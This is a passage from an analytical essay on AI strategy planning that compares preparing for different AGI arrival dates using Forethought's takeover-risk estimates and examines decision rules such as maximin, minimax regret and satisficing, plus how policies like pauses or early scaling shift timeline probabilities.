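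Taylor's printed factors for 2045 give 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.157, not the 0.14 she prints, so either one of the factors or the total is wrong. (MacAskill's 2045 factors give 0.042 instead of 0.043, which makes little difference.) If Taylor's factors are right, a future without takeover is worth about 1.75 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 one, instead of 1.93 times. 2035 still ranks first and 2045 last, but her case against planning for 2045 is weaker, and 2027's lead over 2045 in her estimates shrinks from 50% to about 34%.

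For someone trying to prevent a takeover, the 2027 and 2035 scenarios offer equal leverage when

reduction in 2027 × 0.21 = reduction in 2035 × 0.27.

The reduction in 2027 must therefore be 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 times as large. MacAskill's figures give 0.068 / 0.044, which Forethought reports as 1.54. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points using Taylor's figures, or 1.54 using MacAskill's. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each scenario is.

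Taylor and MacAskill agree fairly well on these ratios, even though Taylor's values are about four times as high. MacAskill's are lower mainly because he is much more pessimistic about people's starting values, and pessimism that applies about equally to every date cancels out of a ratio. That pessimism still affects the choice between the two kinds of work. On MacAskill's figures, a future without takeover has less than 7% of the best achievable value, so improving that future looks much more important than it does on Taylor's.

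### How much the estimates can bear

Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put the 2027 scenario first. In Taylor's table, raising her 2027 estimates for starting values from 57% to 65% and for reflection from 50% to 58% would be enough to put that scenario slightly ahead of 2035, at 0.278 to 0.275.

Those two factors also account for most of the difference. If they were the same in 2027 and 2035, the 2035 future would be worth only about 4% more on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. Yet Taylor calls her numbers for both factors "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection and bargaining. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main drawback of short timelines, but that factor alone raises the value of 2035 over 2027 by only 5% to 8%. The effect is larger if concentration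 of power also includes power shared among, say, a hundred people, because Taylor and MacAskill both counted such cases under starting values.

Views about China have a large effect on the 2045 result. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead at 10%, 30% and 50% in the three scenarios, and the chance that extreme concentration of power follows at about 50%. For the United States, the chances of a decisive lead are 85%, 55% and 35%, and the chances of a coup after one are 22%, 10% and 7%. In 2045, China therefore accounts for 0.50 × 0.50 = 25 percentage points of the risk and the United States for about 2. If a Chinese lead were only as dangerous as an American one, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration would be about 79%, 92% and 94%, rising with each delay. Taylor and MacAskill had expected later arrival to mean a better future until they considered China's growing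 influence.

Their assumption about near-best futures matters at least as much. Many people would value a free and peaceful world even if it fell far short of the best possible one. If a future that avoids the first two failures but not the others is worth half as much as a near-best future, the break-even ratio between 2027 and 2035 falls to about 1.10 on Taylor's probabilities and 1.09 on MacAskill's. For readers with that view, the choice between the two dates depends little on the value of the future and almost entirely on how likely each date is and how much they could reduce the risk.

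### Could people reduce the risk more in 2027?

People who favour planning for short timelines usually argue first that this scenario is neglected. If advanced AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's contribution matters more. Takeover risk is also probably higher, because a fast takeoff gives institutions less time to react and makes weaker, trusted AI systems less useful for monitoring stronger ones. Forethought accepts both points but adds that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns so much about human values from human writing. Short timelines make it more likely that superintelligence comes from this kind of AI.

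In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives two more reasons. People can better predict who will build AI, and how, if it arrives soon, so their plans for that case are more likely to fit. They can also switch to planning for a later date if AI doesn't arrive early, whereas people who prepared for a late arrival can't recover the lost time if it does. The second reason is strong for work that people can postpone, but much weaker for building a research community or negotiating some kinds of treaty, because ten times as many people can't do ten years' work in one year.

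The main reply is that resources and understanding grow over time. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by 2 to 6. Researchers would also know more about which dangers matter. Some important ones, such as AI-enabled coups, have received detailed public analysis only in the last few years.

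But a group with growing resources gains leverage only if the rest of the field doesn't grow faster. If each doubling of the whole field's effort cuts risk by the same amount, a small donor's effect depends on their share of the total. A donor whose money triples by 2035 while the field grows sixfold would then have half as much leverage as before. Forethought expects governments and other philanthropists to spend more if they have longer to prepare, so the growth argument and the neglectedness argument partly cancel out.

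Higher risk doesn't always mean more leverage. Delaney refers to a logistic model of success, in which effort has little effect when success is nearly impossible or nearly certain. In such a model, a small effort changes the chance of avoiding takeover, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*).

| Takeover risk in 2027 | Takeover risk in 2035 | Effect of the same effort in 2027, relative to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
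| 30% | 20% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 20% | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 50% | 0.2 times |

These invented risks show why pessimists don't all focus on short timelines. In the middle row, the 2027 scenario just passes both authors' break-even ratios. In the last row, the 2027 scenario is so close to hopeless that effort does five times as much good in the 2035 scenario. Someone who expects both short timelines and hard alignment may therefore do better by preparing for AI to arrive later, even though they think that less likely.

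Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines a bit stronger overall. He suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which the planner thinks advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Toby Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But Ord, whose median date for transformative AI is 2038, rejected the advice that everyone should work only on projects that would produce results within a year or two. He objected partly because, while one person can sensibly bet on an early date, a whole field that did so would have nothing ready for a later one.

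### Different dates for different people

Forethought concludes that leverage over takeover risk is probably highest on timelines of two to ten years, or about 2028 to 2036 counting from January 2026. For researchers and policy specialists who already know the field and can start at once, it recommends focusing on the early part of that range. Such people are scarce if time is short, and Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that they could reduce risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one, about the difference their ratios require.

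Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because money is harder to use quickly. New organisations need time to hire and train people, and projects that could make good use of tens of billions of dollars by 2027 are hard to find. A slower takeoff might also give funders a long period to pay for human-level AI researchers that people can still control. Funders could expand that workforce much faster than a human one.

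For people trying to improve the longer-term future, Forethought tentatively favours the 2045 scenario. Their work matters only if the world avoids a takeover, which is probably more likely on longer timelines. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one, the same improvement would be worth 50% more in 2045. But people who care about AI safety have unusually good access to today's leading companies, and they could lose it if governments or Chinese developers take over the field. On these invented numbers, 2027 would be the better choice if losing that access reduced the improvement they could make in 2045 by more than a third.

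This recommendation needs care when the aim is to change policy rather than choose a career. The easiest way to prevent a coup might be to write safeguards into the first government contract for very advanced AI, and that opportunity could pass long before 2045. Leverage depends on the goal as well as the date. Delaney, for example, thinks work on AI companies' internal policies can matter on very short timelines, work on American government policy can matter on nearly all timelines, and work on Chinese domestic policy matters more on medium and long ones. A planner should therefore estimate leverage separately for each goal, even if the average across all AI safety work seems to favour one column.

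### Putting probability back in

Forethought deliberately left out how likely the three scenarios are. A reader can include these probabilities by multiplying the break-even ratio by the probability of the 2035 scenario and dividing by that of the 2027 scenario. The table shows how much risk reduction someone must expect in 2027, relative to 2035, before 2027 becomes the better date to prepare for.

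| Probability of 2027 scenario | Probability of 2035 scenario | Taylor's values | MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 30% | 30% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 20% | 0.4 times | 0.5 times |

Forecasts have moved a long way towards the bottom row since January. In April, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised one researcher's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues go further, since a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is close to Forethought's milestone.

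A planner who accepts the November forecasts should give the 2027 column far more weight than Taylor and MacAskill's readers might have given it in January. On the bottom row, even a funder should prepare for 2027 if money would reduce risk at least about half as much there as in 2035. But while an early arrival became more likely over those months, much of the time for influencing it also passed. An eight-year licensing regime has no leverage in the 2027 column, however probable that column becomes, but a company's rules for using AI in its own research could still have a lot because the company can change them in weeks.

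## Decision rules for combining the scores

Planners who have scored every goal in every cell still need a decision rule, a procedure that uses the scores to rank the goals. One rule multiplies each score by the probability of its cell and adds up the results. Several others don't need probabilities. Two planners who agree on every score can therefore choose different goals if they use different rules.

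The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 100 and measure how much each goal would improve the outcome in that cell.

| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause readiness** | 35 | 50 | 35 | 60 |
| **Cooperative regulation** | 50 | 10 | 95 | 65 |
| **Evaluation capacity** | 55 | 30 | 70 | 50 |

Pause readiness means having the laws, monitoring and agreements to halt AI development quickly, and it helps most where alignment is hard. Cooperative regulation means safety rules that governments negotiate with each other and enforce on developers. It takes time, so it does very well in the long-easy cell and very little in the short-hard one. Evaluation capacity means having experts who can test AI for dangerous capabilities, together with the power to act on their findings, and it is of some use in every cell.

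### The rules

In these formulas, *f*(*x*, *s*) is the score of goal *x* in cell *s*, *p*(*s*) is the probability of that cell, and *n* is the number of cells.

| Rule | What planners calculate | What they choose | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Whether *f*(*x*, *s*) ≥ *f*(*y*, *s*) in every cell, and > in at least one | Drop *y* if so | Nothing to drop |
| Expected value | Sum over cells of *p*(*s*) × *f*(*x*, *s*) | Highest | Depends on the probabilities |
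| Equal weights | Sum over cells of *f*(*x*, *s*) / *n* | Highest | Cooperative regulation |
| Maximin | Lowest *f*(*x*, *s*) in any cell | Highest | Pause readiness |
| Hurwicz | *α* × highest score + (1 − *α*) × lowest score | Highest | Depends on *α* |
| Minimax regret | Largest gap in any cell between the best available score and *f*(*x*, *s*) | Lowest | Evaluation capacity |
| Satisficing | Number of cells where *f*(*x*, *s*) ≥ threshold *t* | Highest | Depends on *t* |

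Planners should check for **dominance** first, because it only requires them to rank the goals within each cell. None of these three goals dominates another, and dominance seldom settles the choice between goals designed for different futures. But suppose someone proposes a cheaper form of evaluation, without the power to act on the findings, and it scores 40, 20, 50 and 35. The full version beats it in every cell, so planners can drop the cheaper one unless the saving matters.

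With **equal weights**, cooperative regulation averages 55, evaluation capacity 51.25 and pause readiness 45. The usual justification is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which someone with no reason to think one cell more likely than another should treat them as equally likely. But the result depends on how planners divide up the future, as in the licensing example at the start. Suppose they split the short-hard cell into one with fast takeoff and one with slow, and every goal keeps its old score in both. Evaluation capacity then ranks first, averaging 47 over the five cells, against 46 for each of the others. If they split the cell into three, again with unchanged scores, pause readiness ranks first.

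**Maximin**, which picks the goal with the highest minimum score, avoids that problem because copying a cell doesn't change any goal's lowest score. The lowest scores are 35 for pause readiness, 30 for evaluation capacity and 10 for cooperative regulation, so pause readiness wins. It would still win if cooperative regulation scored a perfect 100 in the other three cells.

**Hurwicz's rule** scores each goal by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. The planner chooses the weight on the best case, *α*, from 0 (pessimistic) to 1 (optimistic). Pause readiness ranks first when *α* is below 0.33, evaluation capacity between 0.33 and 0.44, and cooperative regulation above 0.44. *rapid.robustness.metrics package*, the documentation for software that calculates these rules, gives a default of 0.5, which would select cooperative regulation. The rule ignores all scores between the best and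 worst, so cooperative regulation's scores in the short-easy and long-hard cells could both fall to 11 without changing its Hurwicz score.

For **minimax regret**, planners first work out how far each goal falls short of the best one in each cell.

| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause readiness** | 20 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| **Cooperative regulation** | 5 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
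| **Evaluation capacity** | 0 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 25 |

Evaluation capacity wins because its regret, the number of points by which it trails the best option in a scenario, is never more than 25.

**Satisficing** means looking for something good enough instead of the best. *What Makes A Good Decision* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes a robust version in which people decide what outcome would be good enough, then pick the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. In a grid, that means counting the cells where each option meets the threshold. At a threshold of 35, pause readiness passes in all four cells and the others pass in three. At 50, cooperative regulation and evaluation capacity tie with three. At 60, cooperative regulation leads with two.

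A water agency in Southern California used a count of this kind. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested the agency's 2005 plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, costs and how well the agency carried out the plan. The agency counted the plan as failing if total costs were at least 20% above its best estimate, which happened in nearly 120 cases. Regular checks and corrections would have cut that to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included extra recycling and storage and failed in 25 cases.

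The agency's threshold had a clear meaning because managers can say how large a cost overrun they would accept. It is harder to say what a score of 50 means for the future of AI. The count also treats near misses and disasters alike. With a threshold of 50, cooperative regulation's score of 10 in the short-hard cell counts as one failure, just as a 49 would.

### What happens as one probability changes

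For expected value, let *w* be the probability of the short-hard cell and split the rest equally among the other three. The expected scores are:

- cooperative regulation: 10*w* + 70(1 − *w*)
- evaluation capacity: 30*w* + 58.3(1 − *w*)
- pause readiness: 50*w* + 43.3(1 − *w*)

Cooperative regulation leads until *w* reaches about 0.37, evaluation capacity leads from there to about 0.43, and pause readiness leads above that.

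| Probability of short-hard | Cooperative regulation | Evaluation capacity | Pause readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 55.5 | 44 |
| 25% | 55 | 51.3 | 45 |
| 40% | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 60% | 34 | 41.3 | 47.3 |

Nobody can estimate the chance of short timelines with hard alignment closely enough to tell 36% from 38%, but that precision isn't needed because the goals are almost equally good near the crossing points. At 40%, the best goal is only one point ahead. Large errors matter more, since someone who prepares for a pause when the true chance is 10% gives up 20 points.

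Evaluation capacity is the minimax regret choice for every value of *w*, but it has the highest expected value only when *w* is within a range about six percentage points wide.

### Why the rules disagree

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks each rule into three steps. Planners first keep the scores, turn them into regrets, or mark them as pass or fail. They then choose which scenarios to count and, finally, how to combine the results from those scenarios. For example, maximin and equal weighting both keep the scores, but maximin counts only the worst scenario, while equal weighting averages across all of them. Rules with similar steps usually give similar rankings. Rules with different steps can also agree if one option beats another in most scenarios.

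McPhail and colleagues tested this on three water systems: Adelaide's water supply, with 72 options and 125 scenarios; Lake Como in Italy, where operators have to balance flood protection against irrigation; and the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. For each pair of rules, they counted how often both ranked two options in the same order. The last column below shows the same comparison for the invented table, which has only three pairs of goals.

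| Rules | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties | Invented table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% | 67% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% | 33% |
| Maximin and equal weights | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 0% |

It would be risky to infer from the high numbers that the choice of rule hardly matters for AI policy. A flood defence that works better than another in a moderate flood will often work better in a severe one too, so the options tend to keep their ranking. People design AI policy goals for particular futures, and their ranking can reverse from one cell to the next. Pause readiness, for example, is the best goal in the short-hard cell and the worst in both easy cells.

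The low Adelaide numbers have a different cause. In the worst scenario, many of the options had a reliability of 0%, meaning that supply fell short of demand every year. Maximin therefore ranked them equally, although they performed quite differently in other scenarios. The same could easily happen in an AI grid. On Martin's ten-level scale of alignment difficulty, no approach works at level 10. If planners include a cell where superintelligence arrives at that level, and every goal scores zero there, maximin ranks all the goals equally.

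McPhail and colleagues place maximin and minimax regret at the same, most cautious end of their scale of risk aversion, though they call the scale subjective. Planners using maximin judge a goal by the future where it achieves least, while those using minimax regret judge it by the future where it falls furthest behind the best alternative, and that future can be fairly safe. In the invented table, pause readiness loses under minimax regret because of its 60-point gap in the long-easy cell, which is also where evaluation capacity has its largest regret. A government that adopted minimax regret as a precaution against disaster might not expect missed benefits in the safest cell to determine its choice.

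McPhail and colleagues suggest using regret when planners worry about overinvesting, for example in expensive waterworks that a city turns out not to need. Overinvesting is also one worry about preparing for a pause. They suggest satisficing when the system has to stay within a limit, and rules that focus on extreme scenarios when failure would be severe. The advice is sensible, but an AI strategist usually has all these concerns at once.

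### Regret depends on the menu

Suppose someone adds a fourth goal, long-run alignment research, with scores of 10, 5, 40 and 95. This research is very valuable if timelines are long and alignment is hard, and not much use otherwise. Adding it raises the best available score in the long-hard cell from 65 to 95, which raises the regret of each of the other three goals there by 30.

| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard | Largest regret |
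|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause readiness** | 20 | 0 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| **Cooperative regulation** | 5 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| **Evaluation capacity** | 0 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| **Long-run alignment research** | 45 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

The new goal doesn't win, but cooperative regulation now beats evaluation capacity, 40 to 45, even though neither of those two goals' scores has changed. Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

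Removing a goal can cause the same problem. If planners compare only cooperative regulation and evaluation capacity, cooperative regulation wins because its largest regret is 20, against 25 for evaluation capacity. It also beats pause readiness in a two-way comparison, with a largest regret of 40 against 60. Evaluation capacity won in the original table only because pause readiness raised the best score in the short-hard cell.

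A defender of the regret rule can reply that the choice should depend on which goals are available. If alignment research could add 95 points in the long-hard cell, a government that funds evaluation instead passes up a bigger opportunity than it would have otherwise. This is a good account of what regret measures, but it doesn't explain why the size of an opportunity the government will pass up anyway should change its choice between the remaining goals.

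When goals are ranked by regret, an advocate of cooperative regulation could get it chosen by adding a goal that nobody intends to pursue. Planners can also change the result by accident, for example by listing a treaty that no government would sign. They should calculate regret only over goals that someone could carry out, then repeat the calculation with each goal left out in turn and publish any change in the winner.

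They could also measure regret against a fixed benchmark instead of the best goal on the list, as some methods reviewed by McPhail and colleagues do. A goal's regret then no longer depends on which other goals are listed, but the choice of benchmark affects the result. If the benchmark is 100 in every cell, the goal with the smallest maximum regret is the one with the highest minimum score. This is the same rule as maximin, so pause readiness wins.

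### What the scores have to mean

This arithmetic assumes that the scores measure how much better one result is than another. Often they are closer to a ranking, in which 95 means little more than "the best result in the table". Someone with the same ranking could have written 71 instead, since the next-highest score is 70. Cooperative regulation would then average 49, and evaluation capacity would win under equal weights with an average of 51.25.

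Planners who have only a ranking can use dominance. They can also use maximin if they can rank results across different cells, and satisficing if they can say which results are acceptable. Expected value, equal weights, Hurwicz and minimax regret all require a gap of 10 points to mean the same thing wherever it appears. Anyone using those rules should be able to explain what a point is. They could define it as a reduction of one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe, for example, but converting "promising" to a 4 leaves it undefined.

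Planners who score improvements, as these tables do, can also be misled by maximin. Expected value and regret work with improvements because they depend only on the gaps between goals in the same cell, but maximin also depends on how scores compare across cells. Suppose pause readiness scored 25 in the short-easy cell instead of 35. Evaluation capacity would then win under maximin, 30 to 25, and the planner would reject pause readiness for doing too little in a future where alignment is easy, even though it would still help much more in the short-hard cell.

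To protect the worst-off future, planners have to apply maximin to the outcome itself. Suppose that, without any new policy, the outcome is worth 0 points in the short-hard cell and at least 50 in each of the others. The short-hard cell is still the worst after the improvements from any of the goals are added, and pause readiness again ranks first because it raises that cell to 50. The same correction applies to Hurwicz and satisficing.

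The most serious difficulty is that one scale has to cover both extinction and lost growth. In the hard-alignment cells, most of a goal's score might come from a lower chance of human extinction, while in the easy cells more of it might come from medicines and income that arrive sooner. Planners who score both from 0 to 100 set an exchange rate between them, even if they don't mean to.

The result is sensitive to that rate. If all four cells are equally likely, pause readiness overtakes cooperative regulation once a point in the hard cells is worth about 2.1 points in the easy ones. That is a small adjustment, given how much people disagree about the value of preventing extinction. Raising the chance of hard alignment from 50% to 68% has the same effect, so anyone who sees only the final ranking can't tell whether its author thinks hard alignment is more likely or cares more about extinction.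 Someone who values points in the hard cells 100 times as much would choose pause readiness even if the chance of hard alignment were only about 2.2%.

As with the ranked aims discussed earlier, it is better to score extinction risk and economic benefits separately. Planners can do this by treating extinction risk as a limit, much as McPhail and colleagues treat a city's need for water. They would set a maximum acceptable risk for each cell and compare economic benefits only among the goals that meet it. Perhaps no goal would meet the limit in the cell with short timelines and hard alignment, and planners would then have to say how much extra risk they would accept, and in return for what.

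### The case for rules without probabilities

Lempert and colleagues argue that beginning an analysis with a prediction can lead the parties to dispute the prediction instead of discussing solutions, or to accept it too readily and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

Their example is federal terrorism insurance. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a programme that backed private insurers against very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that, without it, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND instead varied 17 uncertain inputs over thousands of combinations and found that the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover mattered most. In this analysis,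 the programme saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed it.

The case is good evidence against relying on one doubtful assumption, but weaker evidence against using probabilities. An analyst who had assigned some probability to different levels of compensation could have avoided the same mistake. RAND itself used probabilities, since its chart showed expected costs to taxpayers as the two inputs varied.

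*Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines robust satisficing as a rule for choosing policies whose effects last for centuries, where the evidence may be too thin to support any particular set of probabilities. On this view, a planner who assigns a 30% probability to the scenario with short timelines and hard alignment is claiming knowledge that nobody has, and the expected values calculated from that number look more precise than they are. AI forecasters disagree with each other, and their answers change with the wording of the question, which gives this argument some force.

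Mogensen and Thorstad also raise a version of the earlier objection that a grid can hide a forecast. They argue that any measure of how much of the future a goal does well in looks a lot like a probability. If planners divide the short-hard cell into three, with the threshold at 50, pause readiness goes from two passes out of four to four out of six, while cooperative regulation goes from three out of four to three out of six. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the problem may have an answer, but counting cells doesn't provide it.

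Mogensen and Thorstad explain a different advantage of satisficing by comparing it with approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. In a scenario matrix, a goal likewise gets a vote for each cell where it does well enough. This suits rough scores, because a group may agree that a goal is acceptable in a cell long before it agrees whether the score is 60 or 75. The group must still decide how many votes each part of the future should have.

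### Ord's objection to regret

Toby Ord thinks people give too much weight to regret when they choose projects. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he imagines writing a book that takes about five years to have an effect. If transformative AI arrived while the publisher was still typesetting it, he would feel awful about the wasted years. He argues that people should compare projects by expected value instead of trying to avoid feeling like a "chump".

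He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, and he thinks it isn't unusual for a longer project to have ten times the impact of anything the same person could do quickly. If the quick project is worth 1 unit whatever happens, and the long one is worth 10 if AI takes more than five years and nothing otherwise, the long project's expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 1 for the quick one. The long project stays ahead until the chance of AI within five years reaches 90%, so a person can be very unsure about timelines and still choose it.

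Minimax regret also selects the long project, which falls short by 1 unit if AI arrives early, whereas the quick project falls short by 9 if AI arrives late. The people Ord criticises imagine only the regret of having started something too slow, and forget the regret of having spent five years on something small. His example is therefore an objection to one-sided feelings of regret more than to minimax regret.

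Ord's appeal to expected value does count against the rule in other cases. If there is good evidence that the short-hard cell in the first table has only a 5% chance, cooperative regulation has an expected score of 67 and evaluation capacity about 57. A planner who minimises the largest regret still chooses evaluation capacity, giving up about 10 points on average to avoid a 40-point gap in a scenario that will probably never occur. It is hard to see why a planner should ignore such evidence.

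His advice is harder to apply when the evidence supports only a wide range. Suppose the planners can agree only that *w* lies between 25% and 50%. They can compare the goals' expected values at each end of the range and see how much they might lose by choosing wrongly.

| | Shortfall from the best goal if *w* is 25% | Shortfall if *w* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative regulation** | 0 | 6.7 |
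| **Evaluation capacity** | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| **Pause readiness** | 10 | 0 |

Evaluation capacity is the safest compromise because its expected value is never more than 3.8 points below that of the best option. This rule applies minimax regret to the probabilities planners can't rule out instead of to single cells. If they learn that *w* is at most 30%, they can choose cooperative regulation, which has the highest expected value throughout that range.

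In a climate policy study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two by their regret in many simulated futures. They then mapped which policy was preferable under different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from the standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Readers could use the map with their own probabilities. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or large.

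The method also reduces the menu problem. Long-run alignment research doesn't have the highest expected value at any *w* between 25% and 50%, so adding it to the list doesn't change any figure in the last table. An added goal can change the comparison only if it would be the best choice under some probability that the planners take seriously.

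## When the policy changes the scenario

The decision rules above assume that a policy can do well or badly in each cell but can't make any cell more likely. That assumption is reasonable for a small charity choosing research grants, but it is wrong for a pause, which is intended to lengthen timelines. Export controls on chips can widen the gap between leading developers, which changes polarity. A national project can affect three axes at once, because a government that pools chips and researchers may shorten timelines, speed up takeoff and leave one actor in front.

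An axis is *endogenous* when the policy under evaluation affects it. This is a separate problem from correlation between axes, which can exist regardless of what anyone does.

### Two formulas

Let *P*(*s*) be the probability of cell *s*, and *V*(*g*, *s*) the value of the outcome there if someone adopts goal *g*. A standard matrix ranks goals by

**the sum over cells of *P*(*s*) × *V*(*g*, *s*).**

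If the goal also affects which cell occurs, planners need

**the sum over cells of *P*(*s* given *g*) × *V*(*g*, *s*).**

Here *P*(*s* given *g*) is the probability of cell *s* if someone adopts goal *g*, so planners have to estimate what the goal causes, not just what tends to accompany it.

A small effect on timelines can change the ranking. In the invented score table, cooperative regulation averages 55 with equal weights and evaluation capacity averages 51.25. But companies that hear about the coming rules might rush their largest training runs to finish first, which would make short timelines more likely. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the long-easy cell to the short-easy one lowers cooperative regulation's average by 0.45 points, because its score there is 50 instead of 95. Each percentage point that moves from long-hard to short-hard lowers it by 0.55. A shift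 of 3.75 percentage points in each row therefore erases its 3.75-point lead, provided evaluation capacity doesn't affect timelines. That shift raises the chance of short timelines only from 50% to 57.5%.

The scores measure only improvements within a cell. If long timelines are better even without new policy, a policy that pushes the world into a short cell does harm that this calculation still omits. If each long cell is worth 20 points more than the matching short one, cooperative regulation loses its lead when it shifts about 2.7 percentage points per row from long to short.

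The omission matters most for policies that work mainly by delay. If pause readiness moves 10 percentage points of probability from each short cell to the matching long one, its average improvement rises only from 45 to 46, because it does about as much good on either timeline. Counting the 20-point advantage of long timelines brings the total gain to 50. *V*(*g*, *s*) therefore has to be the value of the outcome itself. A planner who uses improvements instead will conclude that delaying AI achieves almost nothing.

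Maximin, minimax regret and satisficing don't capture this benefit, because they don't use probabilities and the delay leaves the score in each cell unchanged. Dominance can also favor the goal with the lower expected value. Suppose goal A leads to an outcome worth 40 on short timelines and 80 on long ones, while B leads to 35 and 75. A is better in both cells. But if A raises the chance of short timelines from 40% to 60% and B leaves it at 40%, A has an expected value of 56 and B has 59.

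### OpenAI's safest quadrant

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relied on an effect of this kind in a 2023 essay on the company's plans. He crossed short and long timelines with slow and fast takeoff, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines with slow takeoff.

This claim is hard to defend as a comparison of cells, because long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would give people just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. It makes sense only as a claim about *P*(*s* given *g*), that takeoff is more likely to be slow if developers start early. Three considerations support this second reading.

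A pause in AI research could leave a stock of unused computing power, usually called a compute overhang. If researchers stopped work for ten years while chipmakers kept improving their products, the first team to resume could use far more computing power than anyone has today. Its AI might skip several intermediate stages. If developers instead use new chips as they appear, each model is only somewhat stronger than the last.

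A later start would also increase the number of actors. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, and most of them said they took the risks seriously. Their training runs needed so much hardware that outsiders could tell who was attempting them. With more companies involved, including Chinese ones, an agreement to slow down at the dangerous moment would be harder to reach.

The argument also depends on time during takeoff being worth more than time before it. This is plausible, since safety researchers can learn more from experiments on very capable systems than on weak ones, and governments often legislate only after they have seen a danger. If an early start removes *a* months before takeoff and adds *b* months during it, and each month of takeoff is worth *v* earlier months, starting early is better when *b* × *v* > *a*. If a company brings AI forward by twelve months and lengthens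 takeoff by six, it does more good than harm only if *v* is more than 2.

### Why an early start may not produce a slow takeoff

A company can choose whether to speed up by training larger models sooner, but nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Takeoff speed depends largely on the technology, for example on how quickly automated researchers can find better algorithms without more chips, so takeoff could be slow or fast whether or not the company speeds up. The figures below are invented probabilities of avoiding a catastrophe.

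| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | 80% | 40% |
| **Long timelines** | 85% | 50% |

If the company doesn't speed up and slow takeoff has a 50% chance, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 67.5%. Speeding up does better only if it raises the chance of slow takeoff above about 69%. Someone who thinks the technology mostly determines takeoff speed has no reason to expect such a large effect.

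The overhang argument also depends on why timelines are long. AI might take ten more years of continuous work, or developers might stop for ten years and then build it quickly. Only the stop leaves a stock of unused computing power, and governments could shrink that stock by limiting chip production too. Rapid AI development also attracts investment in chip factories, so developers who use up spare chips now may increase the supply later. In 2023, companies could still multiply their spending on computing power many times over, so AI that arrived then would have had plenty of room to expand suddenly, which is an overhang in a different sense.

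Better algorithms can also accumulate during a delay. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes mandatory testing periods but doesn't block the training of the next model, partly because delaying training creates an algorithmic overhang. Developers could keep training but couldn't use a new model internally, except for safety tests, until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor. This avoids some of the stored-up progress that worried OpenAI in 2023, without requiring developers to move faster.

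### The argument after three years of scaling

By late 2026, short timelines look much more likely than they did in 2023, but a slow takeoff doesn't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen data after the first and largest stage of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration in the graph over the past year or so. Companies have spent three years using new chips as they became available, and the curve is not obviously gentle. This doesn't refute the argument for scaling early, because nobody can observe what would have happened if companies had waited, and progress might have been more abrupt. But it is evidence against the view that scaling early would be enough to produce a slow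 takeoff.

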